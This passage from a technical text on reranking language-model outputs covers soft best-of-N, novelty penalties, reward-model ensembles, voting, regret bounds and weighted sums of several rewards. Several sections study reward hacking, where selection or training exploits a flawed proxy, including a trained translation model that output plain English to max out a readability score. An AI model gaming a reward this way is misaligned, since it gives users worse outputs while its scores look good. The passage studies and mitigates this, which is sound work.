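Mayrink Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, prove that with $\tau$ fixed and $N$ growing, the output distribution approaches $\pi_\tau$, the exact solution of the RLHF objective with $\beta = \tau$. The reason is that the sum in the denominator of $P(i)$, divided by $N$, is an average over independent samples and settles down to its expected value. For rewards between 0 and 1, the remaining gap is at most

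$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\tau \,\|\, p_{N,\tau}) \le \frac{1}{N} \sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)$$

where $p_{N,\tau}$ is the distribution that soft best-of-N produces. With $\tau = 0.5$, about 140 candidates guarantee a gap below 0.01 nats. With $\tau = 0.1$, the same guarantee takes about 550,000, though this is a worst case.

The existence of a limit is what protects against overoptimisation. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* bounds the divergence of soft best-of-N from the generator, again for rewards between 0 and 1, by

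$$\log \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\,e^{-1/\tau}}$$

which stays below $1/\tau$ however large $N$ becomes. The fraction inside the logarithm also limits how much more likely any single output can become. With $\tau = 0.5$ that is at most 7.4 times, while plain best-of-N can make a misjudged output up to $N$ times as likely.

### Choosing the temperature

Selection makes little use of the reward if the temperature is too high, and it has the same problems as the argmax rule if the temperature is too low. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyzes a simplified model that can be solved exactly and finds that, for a fixed number of candidates, an intermediate temperature gives the lowest error.

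*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposes an algorithm, HedgeTune, for finding it. The algorithm needs a set of outputs with both proxy and true rewards, for example from a judge too expensive for everyday use. It converts the proxy rewards to percentiles $u$ and lowers the temperature until

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(q(u),\, u\big) = 0$$

where $q(u)$ is the true reward at percentile $u$ and the covariance is over the outputs that the rule selects. While the covariance is positive, selected outputs with higher proxy rewards are still truly better on average, so sharper selection helps. Once it turns negative, sharper selection hurts.

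The true reward can have more than one turning point as selection gets stronger, although the paper also states a theorem that rules this out for any bounded true reward. Suppose outputs between the 60th and 90th percentiles of the proxy are good, as are those above the 99.9th, and all others are worthless. Best-of-N then returns a good output 30% of the time with one candidate, 52% with three, 5% with 50 and almost always with 10,000. An algorithm that looks for a single turning point can stop at the wrong one, so plotting the whole curve is safer.

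In a synthetic test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, the proxy reward was wrong only for the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-N with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-N. With learned reward models, tuning either the temperature or $N$ avoided the decline in true reward, so a developer who can measure true quality may not need the soft rule.

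*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* tested how much the quality of the reward matters. A 1-billion-parameter model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, and a language model judged the selected answers. With a weak reward model, plain best-of-N did worse with long lists and soft selection reduced the decline, but all the scores stayed close to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper also gives a theoretical argument for soft selection when the reward is poor, but it relies on comparing upper bounds on the two rules' losses, and a lower upper bound doesn't prove a lower loss.

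Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, measured the effect in simulated robots. At each decision a model proposed 75 short action sequences, and a physics simulator with deliberate errors scored them for safety and progress. They tried four temperatures on 60 tasks, with ten runs each:

| Simulator error | Safe completion, argmax | Safe completion, soft | Runs with a violation, argmax | Runs with a violation, soft |
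|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noisy object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

Without any selection, the robot completed 43.8% of runs safely and broke a safety rule in 10.3%. The soft rule looks better in every row, and its modest gains are plausible, but each row uses a different temperature, picked on the same runs used to measure its success. With 600 runs per setting, each completion rate also has a standard error of about two percentage points.

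### Penalising unusual candidates

Reward models tend to fail on outputs unlike those they learned from. Regularised best-of-N keeps the argmax but subtracts a penalty for being unusual:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} \big[r(x,y) - \lambda\, d(x,y)\big]$$

The penalty that needs the least computation is the negative log-probability, $d = -\log p(y \mid x)$, because the generator has already computed it. It brings back the weaknesses of log-probability, including the preference for short outputs. In the translation example, "He stood me up" has a log-probability of −6.4 and "He put a rabbit on me" has −3.1. The first translation's reward is higher by 0.69, so the rule selects the second translation once $\lambda$ exceeds $0.69/3.3$, or about 0.21.

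Jinnai and colleagues (2024) instead penalise a candidate's distance from the other candidates, using embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text. They use the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into another. When one of the distributions is a single candidate, all the probability has to travel to it, so the distance is just an average:

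$$d(x, y_i) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathrm{dist}(y_i, y_j)$$

*From Curiosity to Caution* criticises this method because the number of comparisons grows with $N^2$. Cosine similarity avoids this, because comparing a candidate once with the mean of all the candidates' normalised embeddings gives its average similarity to them. A bigger problem is that a candidate can differ from the others because it is better.

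### Measuring novelty with the reward model's own features

*From Curiosity to Caution* proposes a penalty that depends on the reward model. It borrows from curiosity methods in reinforcement learning, which reward an agent for reaching states that a small network predicts badly. Here a bad prediction lowers the score:

1. Freeze the reward model and take the activations $T(x,y)$ of one of its inner layers.
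2. Sample ordinary outputs from the generator and train a small network $P(x,y)$ to predict those activations. No quality labels are necessary.
3. For each new candidate, compute the prediction error $\alpha(x,y) = \lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y) \rVert^2$.
4. Standardise the rewards and the errors, and return the candidate with the highest $r(x,y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x,y)$.

The extra cost is one pass through the small network per candidate, since the reward model computes $T$ anyway. The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama generator and lists of up to 512 candidates. The small network learned only from outputs for GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of right answers at the best list length and at 512:

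| Selection by | GSM8K: best, 512 | MATH-500: best, 512 | BigBench-Hard: best, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Low novelty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

The combination did best on GSM8K. On the harder maths problems of MATH-500 and the mixed reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard, novelty alone did better, so adding this reward model's scores made the selection worse. In that situation, a developer would do better to replace the reward model before adding a penalty to it.

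Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In the paper's example, the solution with the highest reward was long, wrong, and did not follow the required answer format. With the penalty, the top solution was a short one that did. Ordinary outputs mostly follow the format, so a novelty penalty will catch such failures, but a simple format check would too.

Accuracy depended heavily on what the predictor was trained to predict. With a randomly initialised target network, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 candidates never exceeded 74.9%. A larger predictor matched the reward model's activations more closely but led to slightly worse selections, apparently because it also predicted the activations for unusual outputs well.

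### Ensembles of reward models

Another way to find unreliable scores is to train several reward models for the same target, for example from different random starting points, and see where they disagree. With $K$ models, the common ways to combine their scores are

$$\bar{r} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k, \qquad r_{\min} = \min_k r_k, \qquad r_{\mathrm{var}} = \bar{r} - \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}_k(r_k)$$

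The system then takes the argmax of the combined score. Suppose three reward models give candidate A scores of 2.0, 2.2 and 1.9, and candidate B scores of 4.5, 1.0 and 1.5. B has the higher mean, 2.33 to 2.03, because one model gave it 4.5. A has the higher minimum, 1.9 to 1.0, and the higher mean minus half the variance, 2.03 to 1.14.

Each reward model trained on comparisons has its own arbitrary constant for each input. These constants don't affect the choice by mean, because they add the same amount to every candidate's average, but they can distort the choice by minimum. If one model scores every candidate 10 points lower than the others do, it supplies every minimum, and the other models have no effect on the choice. Subtracting each model's average score over the candidate list before taking the minimum removes the constants. Differences in scale need standardising too.

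An ensemble can only remove errors that its members don't share. If each model's error has variance $\sigma_e^2$ and any two errors have correlation $c$, the error of the mean has variance

$$\sigma_e^2 \left( c + \frac{1-c}{K} \right)$$

which never falls below $c\,\sigma_e^2$. In the earlier example with equal variances, where 16 candidates gained 1.25 with one noisy reward model and 1.77 with a perfect one, five models with independent errors would gain 1.61. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, five models gain 1.40 and infinitely many only 1.44.

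Neither the minimum nor the variance penalty corrects an error that all the reward models share. Models trained on the same comparisons may all have learned to overrate long answers, and they will then all give a high score to a long, empty one.

The experimental evidence fits this. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) used the design of Gao and colleagues, in which a large reward model stands in for the true reward. Selecting by the ensemble's minimum score, or by its mean score minus a variance penalty, practically eliminated the decline in true reward under best-of-N, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Random label errors are a favorable case, though, because they don't bias all the models in the same direction.

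Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) were more cautious in *Helping or Herding?*. They found that ensembles beat single reward models, and that ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when only the fine-tuning differed. Some reward hacking remained because all the members made similar mistakes. Separate pretraining also takes far more compute, and any ensemble of $K$ models multiplies the compute needed for scoring by $K$.

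*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) generalises the average by giving each reward model its own weight and including the log-probabilities of one or more generators. A weight can be negative, which makes sense for a reward model whose scores tend to fall as true quality rises. Identifying such a model requires some measurements of true quality.

### Agreement among candidates

Candidates also carry information about one another. Minimum Bayes risk decoding uses no reward for individual outputs and returns the candidate most similar to the rest:

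$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_i \in \mathcal{Y}} \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \ne i} u(y_i, y_j)$$

Here $u$ is a similarity score, often a translation metric that treats $y_j$ as the reference. The generator's samples replace the unknown good translations, so the average estimates how well a candidate would score against a human reference. For 512 candidates this takes 261,632 comparisons, since each pair is scored in both orders because swapping the texts may change the score. Measurements by Chen and colleagues showed that this can still take little time compared with generation.

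A strange output that gets too high a reward will rarely resemble many other candidates, so this rule tends to reject it. But the rule also rejects rare good outputs when the generator keeps making the same mistake. In the translation example, the two rabbit sentences resemble each other. If "He put a rabbit on me" has an average similarity of 0.40 to the other three candidates and "He stood me up" has 0.30, the rule selects the rabbit sentence. Regularised best-of-N with an average-distance penalty combines similarity to the other candidates with a reward.

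When outputs end in a short final answer, as in maths, agreement becomes a vote. In reward-weighted voting, each candidate adds its reward to the total for its final answer, and the answer with the highest total wins:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\, a_i = a} r(x, y_i)$$

With every reward set to 1, this is majority voting, which is also what minimum Bayes risk decoding does if $u$ is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise. In the following invented case, seven solutions lead to three answers:

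| Final answer | Rewards of its solutions | Votes | Highest reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 | 4 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 0.8, 0.7 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Majority voting returns 12, best-of-N returns 9 and weighted voting returns 15. The weights in weighted voting have to be non-negative and on a meaningful scale. For example, adding 1 to every reward would raise the totals to 5.0, 3.5 and 1.9, and 12 would win instead. If the reward model was trained on comparisons, its rewards are defined only up to an added constant, so $e^{r/\tau}$ is a better weight. Adding a constant to every reward then multiplies every total by the same factor. With these weights, an answer's share of the total is its probability under soft best-of-N, and weighted voting returns the most probable answer.

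Weighted voting takes as little compute as best-of-N, and if the weights are bounded, a few extreme scores matter less as the number of samples grows. Each answer's share of the total weight approaches a fixed value, proportional to how often the generator gives that answer times its average weight. This also limits what voting can achieve, because a right answer that appears in 1% of samples beats the most common wrong answer, which appears in 30%, only if its average weight is more than 30 times as high.

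### Is plain best-of-N good enough?

Two theory papers disagree about whether developers need anything more than a well-chosen $N$. Adam Block is an author of both. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure a rule by its regret, the expected true reward of some good target distribution $\pi^*$ minus that of the rule. They assume only that the reward model has a small mean squared error on the generator's ordinary outputs:

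$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\big(r(x,y) - q(x,y)\big)^2\right]$$

where $q$ is the true reward. The result also depends on coverage, which is high in cost when the generator rarely produces what the target favors:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{p(y)}\right]$$

They prove that no rule can guarantee a regret below about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$. For best-of-N, leaving out constants and logarithms, their upper bound is

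$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

The first term shrinks as the list becomes more likely to contain an output as good as the target's, and the second accounts for errors in the reward. Selection multiplies the probability of each output by a weight $w$ of at most $N$, whose average is 1, so the average of $w^2$ is at most $N$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error on selected outputs is then at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$.

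Balancing the two terms gives a regret of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ for a fixed coverage coefficient $C$. Huang and colleagues also prove that this bound is tight, since for every $N$ there is a case with modest $C$ in which best-of-N has regret of that order. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, and ignoring constants, the regret is 0.01 for best-of-N and 0.001 for the best possible rule.

Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, reaches the better rate. It penalises the $\chi^2$ divergence, which grows with the squared ratio of the new probabilities to the old, and the resulting distribution is

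$$\pi(y) = p(y)\, \max\left\{\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta},\, 0\right\}$$

Above a cutoff $\lambda$, an output's weight rises in a straight line with its reward. The procedure is:

1. Draw $N$ candidates and find the $\lambda$ at which their average weight is 1.
2. Divide each weight by the largest weight that the reward's range allows, and accept the candidate with that probability.
3. Return the first accepted candidate. If there is none, fall back on another sample or, as in the experiments, on best-of-N.

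For the four translations and $\beta = 0.1$, the cutoff is 0.625. "He stood me up" gets a weight of 2.85, "He did not come to our meeting" gets 1.15, and both rabbit sentences get zero. The number of candidates needed is roughly the reward's range divided by $\beta$. Longer lists don't weaken the guarantee, but the best $\beta$ depends on $\varepsilon$ and $C$, which a developer usually doesn't know.

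Sriraman and Block instead use the win rate by the true reward and the reward model's pairwise error. Tuned best-of-N does well by these measures, as their upper bound showed. They add a matching lower bound: for any rule, there is a case in which its shortfall in win rate is at least of order

$$\min_M \left\{ M\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pair}} + \mathcal{E}_M \right\}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pair}}$ is the pairwise error and $\mathcal{E}_M$ is again the target's excess over $M$ times the generator's probability. No other rule can therefore have a much better worst-case guarantee than tuned best-of-N.

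Best-of-N still gets worse if $N$ is too large, so Sriraman and Block also propose a simple replacement. The system draws $N$ candidates, keeps the top $\lceil N/M \rceil$ by score and returns one of these at random. With $N = 160$ and $M = 16$, it picks among the top ten. The shortfall is at most of order $\mathcal{E}_M + M\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pair}} + 1/N$, and for fixed $M$ this bound shrinks as $N$ grows. They also construct cases in which the $\chi^2$ rule's shortfall in win rate is arbitrarily many times larger, even with the best $\beta$.

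| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the reward model | Mean squared error | Share of pairs misranked |
| Quality of the selection | Expected true reward | Win rate by the true reward |
| Best-of-N with the best N | Can fall well short of the optimum | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Rule that tolerates long lists | $\chi^2$ penalty | Random choice from the top fraction |

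The theorems are consistent with each other, but their measures of success give different weight to rare, outstanding outputs. An output at the 99th percentile of true quality already beats 99% of samples, so finding a better one can raise the win rate by at most one percentage point. It could still raise the expected true reward greatly if the best outputs are worth far more than good ones. Win rate suits a chatbot whose users compare answers, while expected true reward suits a search for one exceptional design, provided that the true reward has meaningful units.

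For right-or-wrong answers, the two papers agree that tuned best-of-N is close to optimal. In this case, the ideal target $\pi^*$ gives each right answer a probability proportional to its probability under the generator $p$, so the ratio $\pi^*/p$ is the same for all right answers. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N achieves the better rate when the largest ratio is no larger than the average.

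Their main experiments all fall into this category, so they can't settle the dispute. With up to 8,192 candidates from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, pessimism had a higher average than best-of-N in 8 of 12 combinations of task and reward model. On GSM8K with the weakest reward model, pessimism improved accuracy over a single sample by 0.9%, while best-of-N lowered it by 5.6%. Many of the other differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also used the best $\beta$ for pessimism but fixed $N$ at a very large value for best-of-N. According to Sriraman and Block, best-of-N with a tuned $N$ mostly did better than pessimism in those experiments, either in accuracy or in the number of samples.

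The shape of the reward model's errors matters as well. Take again the imaginary reward model that ranks everything perfectly except for 1% of outputs, which are worthless and get the highest scores. With percentiles as rewards and very long lists for every rule except best-of-N, the best achievable results are:

| Rule | Best setting | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Plain best-of-N | N = 10 | 0.81 |
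| Soft best-of-N | τ = 0.095 | 0.81 |
| $\chi^2$ penalty | β = 0.029 | 0.84 |
| Random choice from the top fraction | Top seventh | 0.86 |

Choosing at random from the top seventh works best here because it puts the least weight on the very top of the ranking, where all the errors are. If the ranking had no errors, this rule would average only 0.93 for a list of any length, while best-of-N would approach 1 as the list grew.

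## How a weighted sum of rewards picks the winner

The selection rules so far use a single reward, or several reward models trained for the same target. But many tasks involve qualities that can conflict. Wang and colleagues, for example, scored translations separately for accuracy, completeness, fluency and style. The simplest way to combine such scores is a weighted sum, which *ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on interactive optimisation software, credits to Zadeh in 1963.

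### Three candidates and one weight

Suppose a list contains three translations, and two rewards measure their fluency and accuracy. Fluency has weight $w$ and accuracy has weight $1 - w$, with $w$ between 0 and 1:

| Candidate | Fluency | Accuracy | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.7w |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.7w |

A single number $w$ is enough because only the ratio of the weights matters. Doubling both weights would double every sum and leave the winner the same.

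A scores $0.2 + 0.7w$ and C scores $0.9 - 0.7w$, so they tie at $w = 0.5$, where both score 0.55. C wins at lower weights and A wins at higher ones. For example, C wins with 0.69 at $w = 0.3$, and A wins with 0.69 at $w = 0.7$. B never wins because it always scores 0.5, and the higher of the other two scores is never below 0.55.

Any two candidates have a threshold of this kind if each is better on one reward. If the first leads by $g$ on fluency and trails by $l$ on accuracy, it has the higher sum when

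$$w g > (1 - w)\, l, \qquad \text{or} \qquad w > \frac{l}{g + l}$$

A leads C by 0.7 on accuracy and trails it by 0.7 on the other reward, so the winner switches between them at $w = 0.5$. Changing the weight between thresholds doesn't change the winner. On this list, raising $w$ from 0.10 to 0.49 has no effect, while raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 lowers the accuracy of the output from 0.9 to 0.2.

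Each list has its own thresholds, so averages over many inputs change more gradually, though not necessarily evenly. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that in problems with smooth trade-offs, evenly spaced weights usually give unevenly spaced results. A developer who tries $w = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3$ and so on may therefore see almost no change over most of the range and a large change within a single step.

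### Why no weight selects B

B is Pareto-optimal, since A is less accurate and C is less fluent. We can see why it still loses by plotting each candidate as a point, with fluency on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on $w$. Raising the sum moves the line up and to the right, and the winner is the last candidate the line touches.

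That candidate always lies on the boundary of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would form if stretched around all the points. Here the hull is a triangle with B at one corner, but B is on the lower-left side of the edge between A and C, so the moving line always passes B before it leaves the triangle.

We can also show without a picture that B never wins. The midpoint between A and C, (0.55, 0.55), is better than B on both rewards, so its weighted sum is always higher than B's. That sum is the average of A's and C's weighted sums, so at least one of A and C scores as high as the midpoint, and therefore higher than B. In general, a candidate can win or tie for first with some set of positive weights exactly when no weighted average of the candidates' rewards is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one.

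*ParetoChat* uses the standard terms for this distinction, calling a Pareto-optimal point "supported" if some weighted sum selects it and "unsupported" if none does. B is unsupported, but if it scored 0.6 on both rewards, it would lie beyond the line from A to C and win for any $w$ between 3/7 and 4/7.

Unsupported candidates are common. Take two independent rewards without ties, and sort the candidates by the first one, best first. The $k$-th candidate is Pareto-optimal only if it has the highest second reward among the top $k$, which has probability $1/k$. The expected number of Pareto-optimal candidates is therefore

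$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}$$

or 3.4 for 16 candidates and 7.5 for 1,000. If the rewards are normally distributed, only about 2.6 and 3.9 of them are supported. On the longer list, about half of the Pareto-optimal candidates can't win whatever the weights.

The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns that weighted sums tend to pick extreme solutions, which makes them risky when nobody knows the shape of the trade-off in advance. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) calls them "fully compensatory", meaning that a large enough gain on one reward makes up for any loss on another. A reader who wants a translation that is acceptable in both respects might prefer B. Changing the weights won't select B, but a different rule would, such as returning the candidate whose lower reward is highest.

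### What positive weights guarantee

If every weight is positive, the winner is always Pareto-optimal. Suppose that it were not. Some other candidate $y'$ would then match the winner $\hat{y}$ on every reward and beat it on at least one, say reward $k$. The difference between their sums would be

$$\sum_{j} w_j \big[r_j(x, y') - r_j(x, \hat{y})\big] \;\ge\; w_k \big[r_k(x, y') - r_k(x, \hat{y})\big] \;>\; 0$$

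so $y'$ would have the higher sum, and $\hat{y}$ could not have won.

The proof fails if a weight is zero. At $w = 1$, a candidate with rewards (0.9, 0.1) would tie with A, so the system might return it even though A is more accurate. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states the weaker guarantee that still holds: no candidate beats the winner on every reward at once.

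It also gives a condition under which weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal solution. The condition, in terms of rewards, is that the set of all reward combinations that some solution matches or exceeds is convex. A finite candidate list meets this condition only if one candidate is at least as good as all the others on every reward, in which case there is no trade-off. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the version of B with two scores of 0.6 shows. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) cites Geoffrion (1968) for the guarantee and Das and Dennis (1997), among others, for the finding that weighted sums can't reach some Pareto-optimal solutions.

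Pareto-optimality is a modest standard. A meets it despite an accuracy of 0.2, and the proof concerns only the scores, which may be wrong.

### Weight times spread

Adding a constant $c$ to reward $j$ adds $w_j c$ to every candidate's sum, so the winner stays the same, even if $c$ differs from input to input. The arbitrary constants in reward models trained on comparisons therefore don't change the winner, whether such a model is used alone or in a weighted sum.

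Multiplying a reward by a constant does matter. If the fluency scores run from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, A has rewards (9, 0.2) and C has (2, 0.9). They now tie when

$$9w + 0.2(1 - w) = 2w + 0.9(1 - w)$$

which simplifies to $7w = 0.7(1 - w)$, so the switch moves from $w = 0.5$ to $w = 1/11$, or about 0.09. A developer who had chosen $w = 0.3$ to favor accuracy would now get A, the least accurate candidate. B still never wins, because stretching one axis of the plot keeps straight lines straight.

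A reward's weight is a poor guide to its importance unless the reward's scale is also known. When the system compares two candidates, reward $j$ contributes $w_j$ times the difference between their scores on that reward, so its influence depends on its weight times the spread of its scores within the list. A reward that gives every candidate the same score has no influence, however large its weight.

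For the four translations of "Il m'a posé un lapin", for example, the log-probabilities range over 6.6 points and the rewards over only 0.73, so a weight of only about 0.21 on the log-probability is enough to make "He put a rabbit on me" win.

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares a group of outputs for the same prompt by their total reward. They prove that a reward with a larger standard deviation correlates more strongly with the total. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the total are 0.20 and 0.98.

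In one experiment, Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using the sum of BLEURT and a readability score as the reward. In the training run for which they plotted the spread of each score, the readability score consistently had the larger spread. Training raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its BLEURT score from 0.65 to 0.60. One of its translations was just an English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. A language model acting as judge preferred the trained model to the original only 35.6% of the time. When the researchers divided each reward by its standard deviation within the group, the judge preferred the trained model 68.8% of the time, and training raised BLEURT slightly, from 0.65 to 0.66.

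Reranking with the same sum would probably do less damage, because it can only choose among outputs the generator already produces. It would still favor readability over accuracy.

### Normalising over a dataset or within each list

Developers often normalise rewards so that the weights alone express importance. One way is to measure each reward's mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ over a dataset of outputs and use

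$$\sum_{j} w_j\, \frac{r_j(x, y) - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

The means add the same amount to every candidate's score, so the winner is the same as under an ordinary weighted sum with weights $w_j / \sigma_j$. These weights are fixed in advance, so no candidate's score depends on the rest of the list, and adding a losing candidate can't change the winner.

The standard deviation over a dataset can be misleading, however, because it includes differences between inputs. Suppose a reward has a standard deviation of 1 within each list, and its average varies between inputs with a standard deviation of 3. Over the whole dataset, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1 + 9}$, or about 3.2. Dividing by it leaves a standard deviation of 0.32 within each list, so the reward has less than a third of its intended influence. Reward models trained on comparisons are prone to this problem because their constants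 can vary from input to input. Subtracting each list's average before computing the standard deviation over the dataset solves it.

The alternative is to compute the mean and standard deviation separately for each list, so that every reward has the same spread on every list. Ichihara and colleagues prove that shifting or rescaling any reward then doesn't affect the order of the outputs, which helps when a reward's scale is unknown or differs between inputs.

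Normalising scores within the list can exaggerate small differences. If all the translations have accuracy scores between 0.90 and 0.91, this perhaps meaningless difference gets as much influence as a difference in fluency between 0.2 and 0.9.

Another drawback is that a losing candidate can change the winner. Set $w = 0.53$ and rescale each reward so that the lowest score on the list becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Then add a candidate D, which is no better than any of the others on either reward:

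| Candidate | Fluency, accuracy | Sum without D | Sum with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| D | 0.0, 0.2 | | 0.00 |

D comes last, but it increases the width of the fluency range from 0.7 to 0.9. Differences in fluency then count for less, and the winner changes from A to C. Dividing by each list's standard deviation instead of its range also changes the winner in this example.

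Decision theorists call this rank reversal. According to *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025), its systematic study began with Belton and Gear. They showed that adding an inferior or nearly identical option could reorder the original ones in the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method for ranking options on several criteria. Edalatpanah (2026), in *PEJWAK*, traces rank reversals in a supplier-selection example to the same kind of normalisation.

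Belton and Gear proposed dividing by the best option's score instead of normalising over the whole set. A candidate like D then has no effect, because it never has the highest score on any reward. But at $w = 0.53$, a losing candidate with rewards (1.2, 0) would still change the winner from A to C by raising the top fluency score. Dividing by the best score also requires a meaningful zero, which reward models trained on comparisons don't have.

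Normalising within short lists adds randomness as well. If rewards are normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from four candidates is typically off by about 40%, and one from 16 candidates by about 18%, so the effective weights change by similar amounts from one list to the next. For reranking, it is usually safer to scale each reward by a fixed number measured from spreads within lists.

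### How much each reward gains

A normal model gives a rough estimate of how much selection improves each reward. In this model, the rewards of a random sample are jointly normal with covariance matrix $S$, where $S_{jk}$ is the covariance of rewards $j$ and $k$. The vector $w$ contains the weights.

1. The weighted sum $T = w^\top r$ is then normal, with variance $w^\top S w$.
2. Taking the best of $N$ raises $T$ by $m_N \sqrt{w^\top S w}$ on average, where $m_N$ is again the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws.
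3. The covariance of reward $j$ with $T$ is $(Sw)_j$. Each extra point of $T$ therefore comes with an average of $(Sw)_j / (w^\top S w)$ extra points of reward $j$.
4. Selection depends on the rewards only through $T$, so multiplying the results of steps 2 and 3 gives the expected gain in reward $j$:

$$\Delta_j = m_N\, \frac{(Sw)_j}{\sqrt{w^\top S w}}$$

The gain in reward $j$ equals $m_N$ times that reward's standard deviation times its correlation with the weighted sum. The same formula gives the gain in the true reward when selecting by a noisy proxy, with the true reward replacing reward $j$ and the proxy replacing the sum.

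Take two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and equal weights. If their correlation is $\rho$, each gains $m_N \sqrt{(1 + \rho)/2}$. With 16 candidates, $m_N$ is about 1.77:

| Correlation between the rewards | Gain in each reward |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.53 |
| 0 | 1.25 |
| −0.5 | 0.88 |
| −0.9 | 0.39 |

Selecting on one reward alone would raise that reward by 1.77. Selecting on two uncorrelated rewards together would raise each by 71% of that amount. If the two rewards conflict, each rises much less, because few candidates score highly on both.

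With unequal weights, a small loss in one reward can bring a much larger gain in the other. For uncorrelated rewards with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the gains are 1.71 and 0.43. The gain in the first reward is 3% smaller than if we selected on that reward alone, and the gain in the second is 24% of the largest possible.

If the rewards conflict, a small positive weight may not be enough to prevent a loss. With a correlation of −0.5 and the same weights, the first reward still gains 1.71, but the second falls by 0.49. The selected output is then worse on the second reward than a random sample, even though the sum includes that reward with a positive weight. In this case the second reward improves only if its weight is more than half the first one's. More generally, for a negative correlation $\rho$, it improves only if

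$$w_2 \sigma_2 > |\rho|\, w_1 \sigma_1$$

For a fixed number of candidates, adding more rewards to the sum reduces the gain in each one. With $J$ uncorrelated rewards that have equal influence, each gains $m_N / \sqrt{J}$. With 16 candidates, each reward gains 1.25 if there are two rewards and 0.88 if there are four. Raising the gain with four rewards to 1.25 takes about 100 candidates.

The correlations that matter are those among candidates for the same input. Across a whole dataset, accuracy and fluency may rise together only because some sentences are easy to translate, but within a single list, the more literal candidates may be more accurate and less fluent. Real rewards are also not exactly normally distributed, and the formula is least reliable for long lists, where the winner comes from the far tail.

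### Counting one quality twice

Rewards with different names may measure much the same thing. In the scoring scheme of Wang and colleagues, a translation that leaves out a clause could lose points for both accuracy and completeness. With equal weights on all four rewards, the weighted sum would then count that one omission twice.

If the A, B, C example had a second fluency reward identical to the first, weighting all three rewards equally would give fluency a total weight of $w = 2/3$. A would then beat C by 0.67 to 0.43 instead of tying.

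The normal model shows the cost when the two measures agree only approximately. Suppose two fluency rewards have a correlation of 0.9, accuracy is uncorrelated with both, and all standard deviations are 1. With 16 candidates, the gains are:

| Rewards and weights | Gain in each fluency reward | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One fluency reward, equal weights | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Two fluency rewards, equal weights | 1.53 | 0.81 |
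| Two fluency rewards, each with half the weight of accuracy | 1.20 | 1.26 |

Adding the second fluency reward unintentionally reduces the gain in accuracy by about a third. Halving the weights of the two fluency rewards nearly restores the original balance between accuracy and fluency.

Two highly correlated rewards may measure the same quality, or they may measure different qualities that good translations tend to share. If the qualities differ, each reward should have its own weight. Two measures of the same quality can still be useful together, as in an ensemble, but giving each a full weight doubles any error they share.

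### Noisy-channel reranking

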